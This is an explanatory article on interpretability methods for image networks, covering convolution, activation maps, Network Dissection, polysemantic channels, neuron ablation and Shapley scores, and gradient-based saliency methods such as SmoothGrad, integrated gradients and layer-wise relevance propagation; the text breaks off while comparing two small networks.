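# Activation maps and saliency maps: what they show about an image and what they miss in the network's patterns of neurons

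## How an image network stores what it detects

An activation map shows where in an image a single detector inside a neural network responds. A saliency map shows how much each part of the image influenced the network's answer. Both usually appear as heatmaps, overlays in which warmer colours stand for larger numbers. People use them to check, for example, whether a network labels a photograph "dog" because of the dog or because of the lawn behind it.

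Activation maps and saliency maps both use the numbers a network computes as it labels an image. Researchers designed most of these maps for convolutional neural networks, which slide small detectors across the image. These networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, according to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025).

### From pixels to class scores

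A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. The main component of a layer is the filter, a small block of weights learned in training. The filter slides over the layer's input, and at each position the computer multiplies each number under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. This sum is a dot product, and the whole sliding operation is called convolution.

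The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* works through a small example. The input has rows (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5) and (6, 7, 8), and the filter has rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). In the top left corner, the filter covers 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the response is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. Moving the filter one step to the right gives 25, and the two lower positions give 37 and 43. The output is a 2 × 2 grid because the filter fits in only four places. Many networks add a border of zeros around the input to stop the grid from shrinking. The bottom right response is the highest because the input numbers are highest there. A high response can mean a good match with the filter, a strong input, or both.

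The same chapter has a filter that does something recognisable: two weights side by side, 1 and −1. On an image of a black stripe (0) against white (1), the response is 0 wherever neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 where white gives way to black, and −1 where black gives way to white. Turn the image on its side and every response is 0. The filter is a detector of vertical edges. Nobody has to write such weights by hand, either. When the chapter's code started from random weights and adjusted them to reproduce the right outputs, ten rounds brought them to about 1.04 and −0.93. (Strictly speaking the operation is cross-correlation, since textbook convolution flips the filter first. With learned weights the difference has no effect on the output.)

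Real filters also have depth. In the example that Li and colleagues use, the image measures 32 × 32 pixels with three colours, and a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights computes 75 products at each stop, plus a constant called the bias. It fits in 28 × 28 places. The responses of one filter at all positions make up a channel, so six filters produce six channels of 28 × 28 numbers. A 5 × 5 filter in the next layer must then be 5 × 5 × 6, because it spans all six channels at once. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, write the general rule, leaving out the bias, as

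Y[h, i, j] = Σ W[h, r, s, t] · X[r, i+s, j+t]

where X is the layer's input, W holds the weights and Y is the output. The index h picks the filter, i and j give the position, and the sum runs over the places s and t inside the window and over every input channel r. Because of that sum over r, a filter in an ordinary convolutional layer responds to a weighted combination of the channels before it, never to one of them in isolation.

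Two simpler operations, ReLU and pooling, usually follow. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero. In the stripe example, it removes the −1 responses, so the edge detector now responds only to white-to-black edges. Pooling shrinks the grid. Max pooling, the common type, keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, so a block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. This gives the network some tolerance to small shifts in the image but discards the 6's exact position within its block.

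In an image network, a neuron is one filter at one position. Its receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer, this region is the same size as the filter. Each further layer of K × K filters widens it by K − 1 pixels, so after L layers it measures 1 + L(K − 1) pixels on a side. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters, for example, give a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster because it shrinks the grid, so one step on the grid spans several pixels of the image.

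The network's last layers combine what the earlier layers detected into one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Many networks in this field were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and output 1,000 logits, one for each of ImageNet's standard classes.

### One layer, two slices

VGG16 is an image network from 2014 that researchers still analyze in studies of this kind. It consists of 3 × 3 filters with 2 × 2 max pooling in between, according to Maji's lecture slides (2026). An input image is 224 × 224 pixels, and four rounds of pooling reduce the grid to 14 × 14. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, applies 512 filters across that grid, so it holds 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 numbers for each image.

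All of a layer's responses to one image form the activation tensor, an array of numbers arranged by channel, height and width. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article on visualising networks, describes it as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detectors.

Each slice of the cube along the image plane is a channel, which holds one detector's responses at all 196 positions. A cut through the depth of the cube at a single position gives an activation vector, which holds the responses of all 512 detectors at that position. Praggastis and colleagues write channels as Y[r, :, :] and activation vectors, which they call spatial activations, as Y[:, i, j], where a colon means "take everything along this axis". Both views contain the same numbers. For example, six maps of 28 × 28 hold the same 4,704 values as a 28 × 28 grid of six-number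 vectors.

The channel axis differs from the row and column axes. Fleuret points out in *Convolutions* that the filter moves across rows and columns but not across channels. Neighbouring positions correspond to neighbouring parts of the photograph, so a channel can be drawn as a picture that viewers can read. Neighbouring channels, such as 12 and 13, may be unrelated because their order is an accident of training. An activation vector therefore has no natural picture, which partly explains why most published images of a network's insides show activations by position.

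An activation vector can depend on a much larger part of the image than its position in the grid suggests. In VGG16, the receptive field of each neuron in conv5_3, calculated layer by layer, is 196 pixels on a side, and the image is only 224 pixels wide. (The layer also has 196 positions, but this is a coincidence.) A vector near the middle of the grid can therefore depend on most of the photograph, even though a heatmap will place it over one small square. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) wanted vectors that represent an object and not its background, so they traced each position back to its receptive field, counted the object's pixels inside it, and kept the positions with the highest counts.

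### Why one channel is not enough

A local pattern is the combination of channel responses at one position or in a small neighbourhood, within a layer or across layers. The simplest example is a single activation vector. Local patterns matter because one channel's response can be ambiguous on its own.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from ResNet-50, another widely studied network. Channel 1660 of the second-to-last layer responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If the network gives clocks and cauliflowers different labels while channel 1660 is high for both, some other channels in that layer must respond differently to them.

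The paper looked for the difference one layer earlier by estimating how much each channel there contributed to channel 1660 for each of the two classes. The estimate multiplies a channel's activation by the rate at which channel 1660 rises with it, sums over positions, and averages over the training images of the class. The two resulting lists had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 means they have the same proportions and 0 means they have nothing in common. This is just below the paper's chosen cutoff of 0.5 for calling a channel polysemantic, so the label alone is not very strong evidence.

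More convincingly, they then replaced the channel with two copies, removing the connections typical of cauliflowers from the first and those typical of clocks from the second, and added a third channel to correct for whatever the copies had in common. On images outside the training set, the first copy closely matched the original channel's response to clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the second did the reverse. Across all the polysemantic channels they found in that layer, the copies averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own class, and −9% and −21% on the other. The pattern of the preceding layer contains the information that separates the two meanings, but the single number in channel 1660 does not.

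*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) examines how often image networks spread a concept over several filters. It argues that this must happen for at least some concepts, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are things worth recognising in a complex scene. The study used more than 60,000 images annotated for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to whole scenes. For each concept, it compared the best single filter in a layer with a trained weighted combination of all the layer's filters. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, the combination did at least as well as the single filter for 75.7% of concepts at outlining the concept, and for 88.1% at detecting whether it was in the image. Both were scored on images held back from training, so the extra weights alone do not explain the combination's advantage. The single filter did better mostly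 on concepts with few examples or very small objects.

The number of filters needed varied widely. In the outlining task, performance peaked at about 8 filters for materials and for parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Filters also served several concepts at once. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. This overlap is much less confusing than that of clocks and cauliflowers, since "torso of a farm animal" is arguably a single meaning. But the filter's activation alone does not identify the animal, which requires the other filters.

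*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps common combinations of neurons across a million images. It compares neurons to letters and their combinations to words. All English words are spelled with the same 26 letters, but someone who knew only the letters would know little about what people write with them.

Vision transformers, which have largely displaced convolutional networks since 2021, split the image into patches and carry one vector for each patch from layer to layer. This vector serves as the activation vector, and its combination of values is again a local pattern.

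### Three things called a map

An activation map is one channel of the activation tensor shown as a picture. For conv5_3 it is a 14 × 14 grid, usually enlarged and laid over the photograph. The computation doesn't depend on a class, so a given filter's map is the same whether one wants to explain the label "dog" or the label "sofa". Many authors call it a feature map, although Purvine and colleagues use that term for the whole tensor.

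A class activation map is a weighted sum of all of a layer's activation maps. The weights depend on the class, so "dog" and "sofa" produce different maps from the same activations. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021), a paper on tracing a network's errors to particular filters, lists these weighted sums separately from methods that compute gradients with respect to the pixels.

"Saliency map" is the broadest of the three terms and includes class activation maps. It covers any attribution (a division of the credit for an output) that scores the positions of an image and displays the scores as a heatmap. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) adds that a saliency map explains only one example, so each new image needs its own map.

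An activation map and a saliency map of the same photograph can highlight completely different regions and both be correct. Suppose a filter responds to grass, but the logit for "labrador" barely depends on that filter. The filter's activation map will be bright across any lawn in the photograph, while a faithful saliency map for "labrador" could leave the lawn dark.

"Saliency map" also has an older meaning. In research on human vision, it is a map that predicts where people will look. *What Catches the Eye?* (2018) studies networks trained to make these predictions and scores their neurons by how well each one predicts gaze. The two kinds of map are easy to confuse because they share a name, but they need different tests. Researchers can check a gaze map against eye-tracker recordings of where people looked. No instrument directly records which pixels a network relied on, and a heatmap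 that matches human gaze perfectly may still be wrong about the network.

The conv5_3 layer holds 100,352 numbers, one for each of 512 channels at each of 196 positions. A heatmap over this layer has one cell per position. An activation map fills the cells with values from one channel and leaves out the other 511. A class activation map combines all 512 channels into one value per cell. A pixel-level saliency map shows scores for the pixels of the input image and none of the layer's numbers.

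## Activation maps of single filters

Making an activation map involves running a photograph through the network, taking one channel of a chosen layer's activation tensor, enlarging it to the size of the photograph and overlaying it as a heatmap. In VGG16's conv5_3 layer, each number covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Software usually blends neighbouring values as it enlarges the grid, which turns the squares into blobs whose smooth outlines come from the blending, not the network.

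The colours in an overlay also don't always show how strongly a filter responds. In *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) normalised every map before comparing it with the image, and many overlays are normalised too. This makes it easy to compare where different filters respond, but a channel that peaks at 0.3 can have the same colour at its peak as one that peaks at 30.

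The overlay shows where in this image the filter gave high values, but not what the filter detects. If the map is bright over a dog's muzzle, the filter could be detecting muzzles, fur, or dark round spots. It also doesn't show whether the network's answer depended on the filter, because the map contains nothing from the layers above.

### Giving a filter a meaning

Researchers need more than one photograph to find out what a filter detects. The simplest approach is to run thousands of images through the network and collect the ones that activate the filter most. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out that this makes it hard to tell apart things that often appear together. If the top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, the filter may respond to the dog, the ball or both.

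Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced each response back to the pixels behind it. Their method, deconvolution, keeps one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and works backwards through the network. At each layer it performs up to three operations:

1. Unpooling. On the way up, the method records where the largest number in each pooling block was. On the way down, it puts the value back in that place.
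2. Rectifying. ReLU removes any negative values.
3. Filtering. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value back over the window it came from.

The result is a picture of the structures that caused the activation. Zeiler and Fergus made these pictures for the nine strongest activations of each filter they showed. For one filter in the fifth layer, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolution pictures all showed the grass in the background. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, some in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

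The recorded pooling positions come from one photograph, so each picture resembles a piece of that photograph. Some of the picture's crisp detail therefore comes from the photograph and gives little information about the filter. Still, a simple check supported the pictures. When Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square to cover the region shown in the picture, the filter's activity dropped sharply.

Researchers can also do without photographs. They start from random noise and adjust its pixels step by step to raise the filter's response. *Learned Features* writes the goal as

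img* = arg max Σ h[n, x, y, z](img)

where h is the activation of channel z in layer n at position (x, y), and the sum runs over all positions. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. To keep the result from looking like noise, programs may shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, or penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

For one neuron in Inception V1, this search produced images of wheels. Searching for the lowest possible response instead produced something that seems to have eyes. An activation map taken after ReLU would not show the negative responses.

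Experiments with people can test how well such pictures convey what a filter does. In the set-up described in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), participants see nine images that excite a neuron most and nine that excite it least. They then choose which of two new images also excites it strongly, and the share of correct choices is the neuron's score. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) also ran an experiment with people, and found that scale alone did not make vision models more interpretable. But even a high score covers only the extremes of a neuron's responses. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that pictures of the inputs that excite a neuron most encourage people to assume that these pictures represent its general behaviour.

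### Network Dissection

Networks have thousands of filters, far too many to judge by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job with Broden, the annotated image collection that Fong and Vedaldi later used. Most of Broden's labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The method treats each filter as if its only task were to outline a concept:

1. Run every image through the network and collect the filter's activation maps.
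2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's responses exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of each concept.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here M is the marked region and L is the labelled region. Both sums run over all images with at least one label in the same category as the concept, such as objects or textures. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A filter counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it is named after the concept that gave that score.

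That cutoff is lenient, since marked and labelled regions of equal size would reach it by sharing only about 8% of their area. But the 0.5% threshold makes high scores impossible for very common concepts. If a concept filled 10% of all pixels, a filter that never responded outside it could score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

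In their project slides, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues give counts of object detectors in the last convolutional layer. Places is a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

| Network | Trained on | Channels in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
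| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |

The project also published lists of units matched to concepts that include parts, textures, scenes, materials and colours. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes an AlexNet trained on Places. The totals were lower for two networks that learned without human labels. *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes one trained to predict the sound that goes with a video frame, and *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes one trained to predict the camera's movement.

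According to the figures in *Learned Features*, 319 of the 512 channels in the conv5_3 layer of VGG16, trained on ImageNet, matched some concept, and 91 of those matched "dog". So many probably matched "dog" because ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds.

Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the labels for the AlexNet trained on Places. People could describe 194 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. For those filters, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few suitable words for simple colours and textures.

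Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are easier to interpret than random mixtures of filters. Earlier work had found no difference. They used a rotation, which loses no information, to replace the 256 channels of that layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The layers above can undo the rotation exactly, so the network could still give the same answers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers of a similar network in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

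Training tends to line up recognisable concepts with single filters, even though the network doesn't need this to classify well. But this finding comes from comparing single filters with random mixtures of filters. The trained combinations that Fong and Vedaldi tested usually did at least as well as the best single filter.

### One filter, several meanings

Network Dissection gives each filter only its best label, so a second meaning can go unnoticed. Its project page lists channel 759 in one layer of the network GoogLeNet as an airplane detector, with a score of 0.144, more than three times the cutoff. The paper describes the same channel as responding to jets and white ellipsoids.

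*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stranger combinations that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the same layer as the channel for clocks and cauliflowers. One channel responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. An earlier sign of this was that images synthesised to excite a single neuron often mix unrelated objects and textures, according to *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025).

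A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has channels, so the concepts have to share channels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes naming individual neurons as early work and cites superposition as a reason why many neurons are hard to describe with a single name.

Newer networks have the same problem. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a neuron in the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, for which the images that activate it most strongly have no common subject. Its method splits such a neuron into several subunits, much as Hesse and colleagues split the channel for clocks and cauliflowers, but without using class labels. The method finds the places in many images where the neuron responds most strongly and computes how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed at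 each place. It then groups places with similar lists of contributions and treats each group as one meaning.

*DUNE* then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits, one for each group. The divided weights add up to the originals, so the subunits together reproduce the neuron's response exactly and the network's predictions don't change. Sparse autoencoders, a more common tool for this purpose, reproduce a layer only approximately. *DUNE* matched or beat the alternatives across several models on measures of how well each subunit responds to only one subject. But it forms its groups from the neuron's strongest responses, so it can miss a meaning that appears only in weaker ones.

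### Strong responses with little effect

Many filters can also respond to the same thing, and an overlay shows only one of them. He et al. took a VGG16 trained to recognise objects and measured its responses at points where people had looked at animals' heads. In layer conv5_2, the average response at those points was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the channel's own mean for 50 of the 512 channels.

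With so much overlap, a strong response may matter little to the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid their grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded the response of the strongest filter in the fifth layer and the probability of the correct class, "car wheel". The filter responded to text on the car, but the probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest filter responded to people's faces, while the correct class, "Afghan hound", depended on the dog. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, remarks that the two kinds of map seem uncorrelated in these examples. However, there are only three photographs, and in the third both the filter and the output depended on a dog's face.

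Larger experiments removed filters and measured how much the network's performance dropped. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether filters that respond mainly to one class matter more than others, and found that they did not. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, more selective filters tended to matter less, with a correlation of −0.428 between a filter's selectivity and its importance.

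*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because removing one selective filter barely changes it but can badly hurt recognition of particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that redundancy among filters weakens both results. If two filters do the same job, removing only one of them does no damage, so both appear useless.

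Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. The score of filter i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where n is the number of filters, S is any set of the other filters, V(S) is the network's performance with only the filters in S working, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In words, the score is the average gain from switching the filter on, over all the states that the rest of the network could be in. Suppose two filters are exact duplicates and the network works perfectly with either one, but not at all without both. Removing one from the full network costs nothing, yet each gets a score of ½, because each is essential when the other is off.

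Ghorbani and Zou switched off a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, rather than at zero, so the layers above still received values of a normal size. Trying every set of filters would have taken far too long, so they sampled random orders of removal and used most of the computation on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

"Neuron Shapley: Discovering the Responsible Neurons" scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 cut it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, about twice as many had to be removed to cause the same drop in accuracy.

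Many of the critical filters are in early layers and detect simple things, such as black against white or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces. The importance scores describe accuracy over a whole collection of images, so a high score doesn't make a filter informative about any one photograph. A filter for vertical stripes may be critical simply because many later filters depend on it.

Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters by their effect on one class at a time, leaving out the 20% that mattered most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 highest-scoring filters for a class sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise that class but left overall performance intact. One critical filter for "zebra" detects diagonal stripes. One for "dumbbell" responds to the shape of a dumbbell, and another responds to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include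 someone lifting them.

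## Saliency maps from gradients and backward passes

Saliency maps start from the network's answer, because a filter may respond strongly yet hardly affect it. Many methods work backward from the logit of one class to a score for each pixel.

The score can measure two different things. Sensitivity is how much the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the logit the pixel accounts for. In a linear model, where the logit is

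S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

the sensitivity to pixel i is its weight wᵢ, and the pixel's contribution is wᵢxᵢ. A pixel with a large weight and a value of 0 has high sensitivity and contributes nothing. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so every method needs a substitute. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, trace many of their failures to the choices behind that substitute, such as the image used for comparison or the rule for passing credit backwards.

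### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated the network as if it were linear in the immediate neighbourhood of the image I₀:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here S is the logit of the chosen class. The gradient w holds one slope for every colour value of every pixel. Making the map takes three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest logit.
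2. Compute w by backpropagation, the same procedure that finds slopes during training. The weights stay fixed, and the calculation continues down to the pixels.
3. Drop the minus signs and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the logit most. Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object, and tested this in ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest, which requires a box around each object. A gradient map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a segmentation program to outline the object by colour. They gave it the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had learned from boxes drawn by people, while Simonyan's network had seen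 only class labels.

Dropping the signs also loses information, although the signs can be hard to read. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a ball. The gradient is positive for a white ball on a dark background, because brightening the ball helps the network recognise it, and negative for a dark ball on a bright background. They also cap the highest 1% of values before drawing the map, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest look black.

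### Guided backpropagation

A true gradient passes backwards through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive, because elsewhere the neuron was off and a tiny change to its input would not have changed its output. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution ignores whether the neuron was on and instead sets negative values in the backward signal to zero. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two calculations are otherwise almost identical.

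Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions and named the result guided backpropagation. A value passes only if the neuron was on and the value itself is positive. For four neurons, the rules work out as follows:

| Input to the ReLU | Value arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
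| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without pooling layers. Deconvolution therefore had no recorded pooling positions to use and did not produce sharp pictures of the higher layers, but guided backpropagation did.

The output of guided backpropagation is no longer a gradient, so a pixel's value is not the rate at which anything changes. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a bright pixel has at least one path to the output along which every neuron is on and every slope is positive. A dark pixel may still matter a great deal. If a path contains two negative slopes, their product is positive and the pixel raises the logit, but guided backpropagation discards the path.

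The sharp detail in guided backpropagation maps is also a poor guide to the class. Smilkov and colleagues compared four methods' maps for two objects in the same photograph, such as a cat and a dog, and guided backpropagation seemed the worst at distinguishing the objects. Its maps look much the same even after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps tend to be speckled, possibly because a ReLU network is made of many small linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Smilkov and colleagues checked how much the gradient changes over a very short distance by moving an image towards a noisy copy that people could not tell from the original. The network labelled every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for one pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely.

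Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M each time, and averages the maps:

M_smooth(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 samples. Across 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients. The researchers judged this by eye, since nobody knew what the correct maps were.

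SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but for a slightly different network. Sarpong and Commey show that the average gradient is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. This holds only if the software averages the gradients with their signs. If it removes the signs first, the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed network.

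The noise that SmoothGrad adds can also push pixel values out of range. A pure white pixel, for instance, becomes brighter than white in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these impossible values add further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example in which an input clearly matters but its gradient is zero:

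f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A gradient can miss an input's contribution when the output has stopped changing with that input, which is called saturation. For example, a function might output 0 at x = 0, rise steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stay at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change in x wouldn't change the output. But the output would be 0 if x were 0, so x accounts for all of it. In an image network, saturation can happen when a feature is so clearly present that a little more or less of it makes no difference. Multiplying the gradient by the input is a common way to turn sensitivity into contribution, but it doesn't help here, since 2 × 0 is still 0.

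Gradients can mislead even when saturation is only partial. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope has fallen to 0.034 by x = 1, so a gradient map there would make the input look almost irrelevant.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, measures the slope all the way from a baseline x′ to the image x:

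IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output for the chosen class, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Make a series of blends between the baseline and the photograph. With a black baseline, they look like the photograph at increasing brightness.
3. Compute the gradient for each blend and average the gradients.
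4. Multiply each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline.

In the first example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

The result always adds up in this way, a property known as completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

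Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of each score meaningful. A pixel with a score of 0.02 accounts for 0.02 of the difference between the network's outputs at the two ends of the path. Plain gradients need not add up to that difference.

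Completeness also lets users check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total. In the small example, 20 blends are not enough if the software counts the slope at the corner (x = 1) as zero. The sum is then 0.9 instead of 1, whereas 300 blends give 0.993.

However, a correct total can be divided among the inputs in more than one way. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to it. The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou applied to filters, gives each input ½, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

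### What a baseline costs

The choice of baseline can change the map greatly. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input doesn't change along the path, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, because each describes the change in output from its own baseline.

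Any pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. With a black baseline, the map leaves a black ball on a white background blank, even when the network correctly finds the ball. Sundararajan and colleagues considered black the natural baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects. Sarpong and Commey call it almost always wrong for images, because black pixels can be evidence too.

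The alternatives also have drawbacks. An average of ImageNet's photographs is a uniform grey, which hides grey pixels. A blurred copy of the photograph hides any area that was already smooth. Using many training images as baselines and averaging the results avoids depending on one colour, but with 20 baselines and 50 blends for each, a single map requires 1,000 gradients. The network may also behave oddly on the blends, since they can look unlike anything in its training data.

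A baseline with a score near zero isn't necessarily neutral either. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed distortion that brings its score for "elephant" to zero. Using this photograph as the baseline for an image of an elephant would put traces of the distortion into the map.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided the output itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the logit as a quantity of relevance and passes it down one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides the relevance it received among its inputs, in proportion to what each input added to the neuron's sum:

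Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. Repeating this down to the image gives a relevance for each colour value, and adding the three relevances at each pixel gives the heatmap. If the biases receive no relevance, the pixels' relevances add up to the logit.

The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.99 add up to 0.01, so one unit of relevance is split into 300 and −299. A common variant, the ε-rule, prevents this by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the sum. With ε = 1, the two inputs receive about 2.97 and −2.96. These numbers are reasonable, but they add up to only 0.01, so 99% of the relevance has disappeared. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation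 methods* used ε = 1 in the final layer of a network for microscope images of tissue, and a different rule in the convolutional layers.

LRP maps can show that a network uses an object's surroundings. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, found that a network's evidence for "chair" in living rooms included the chandelier. They also made coarser maps by stopping the rule at a chosen layer and spreading the relevance evenly from there down. The coarse maps showed which areas the network relied on, while the full maps highlighted edges.

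Whether LRP depends on how a network is built is disputed. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

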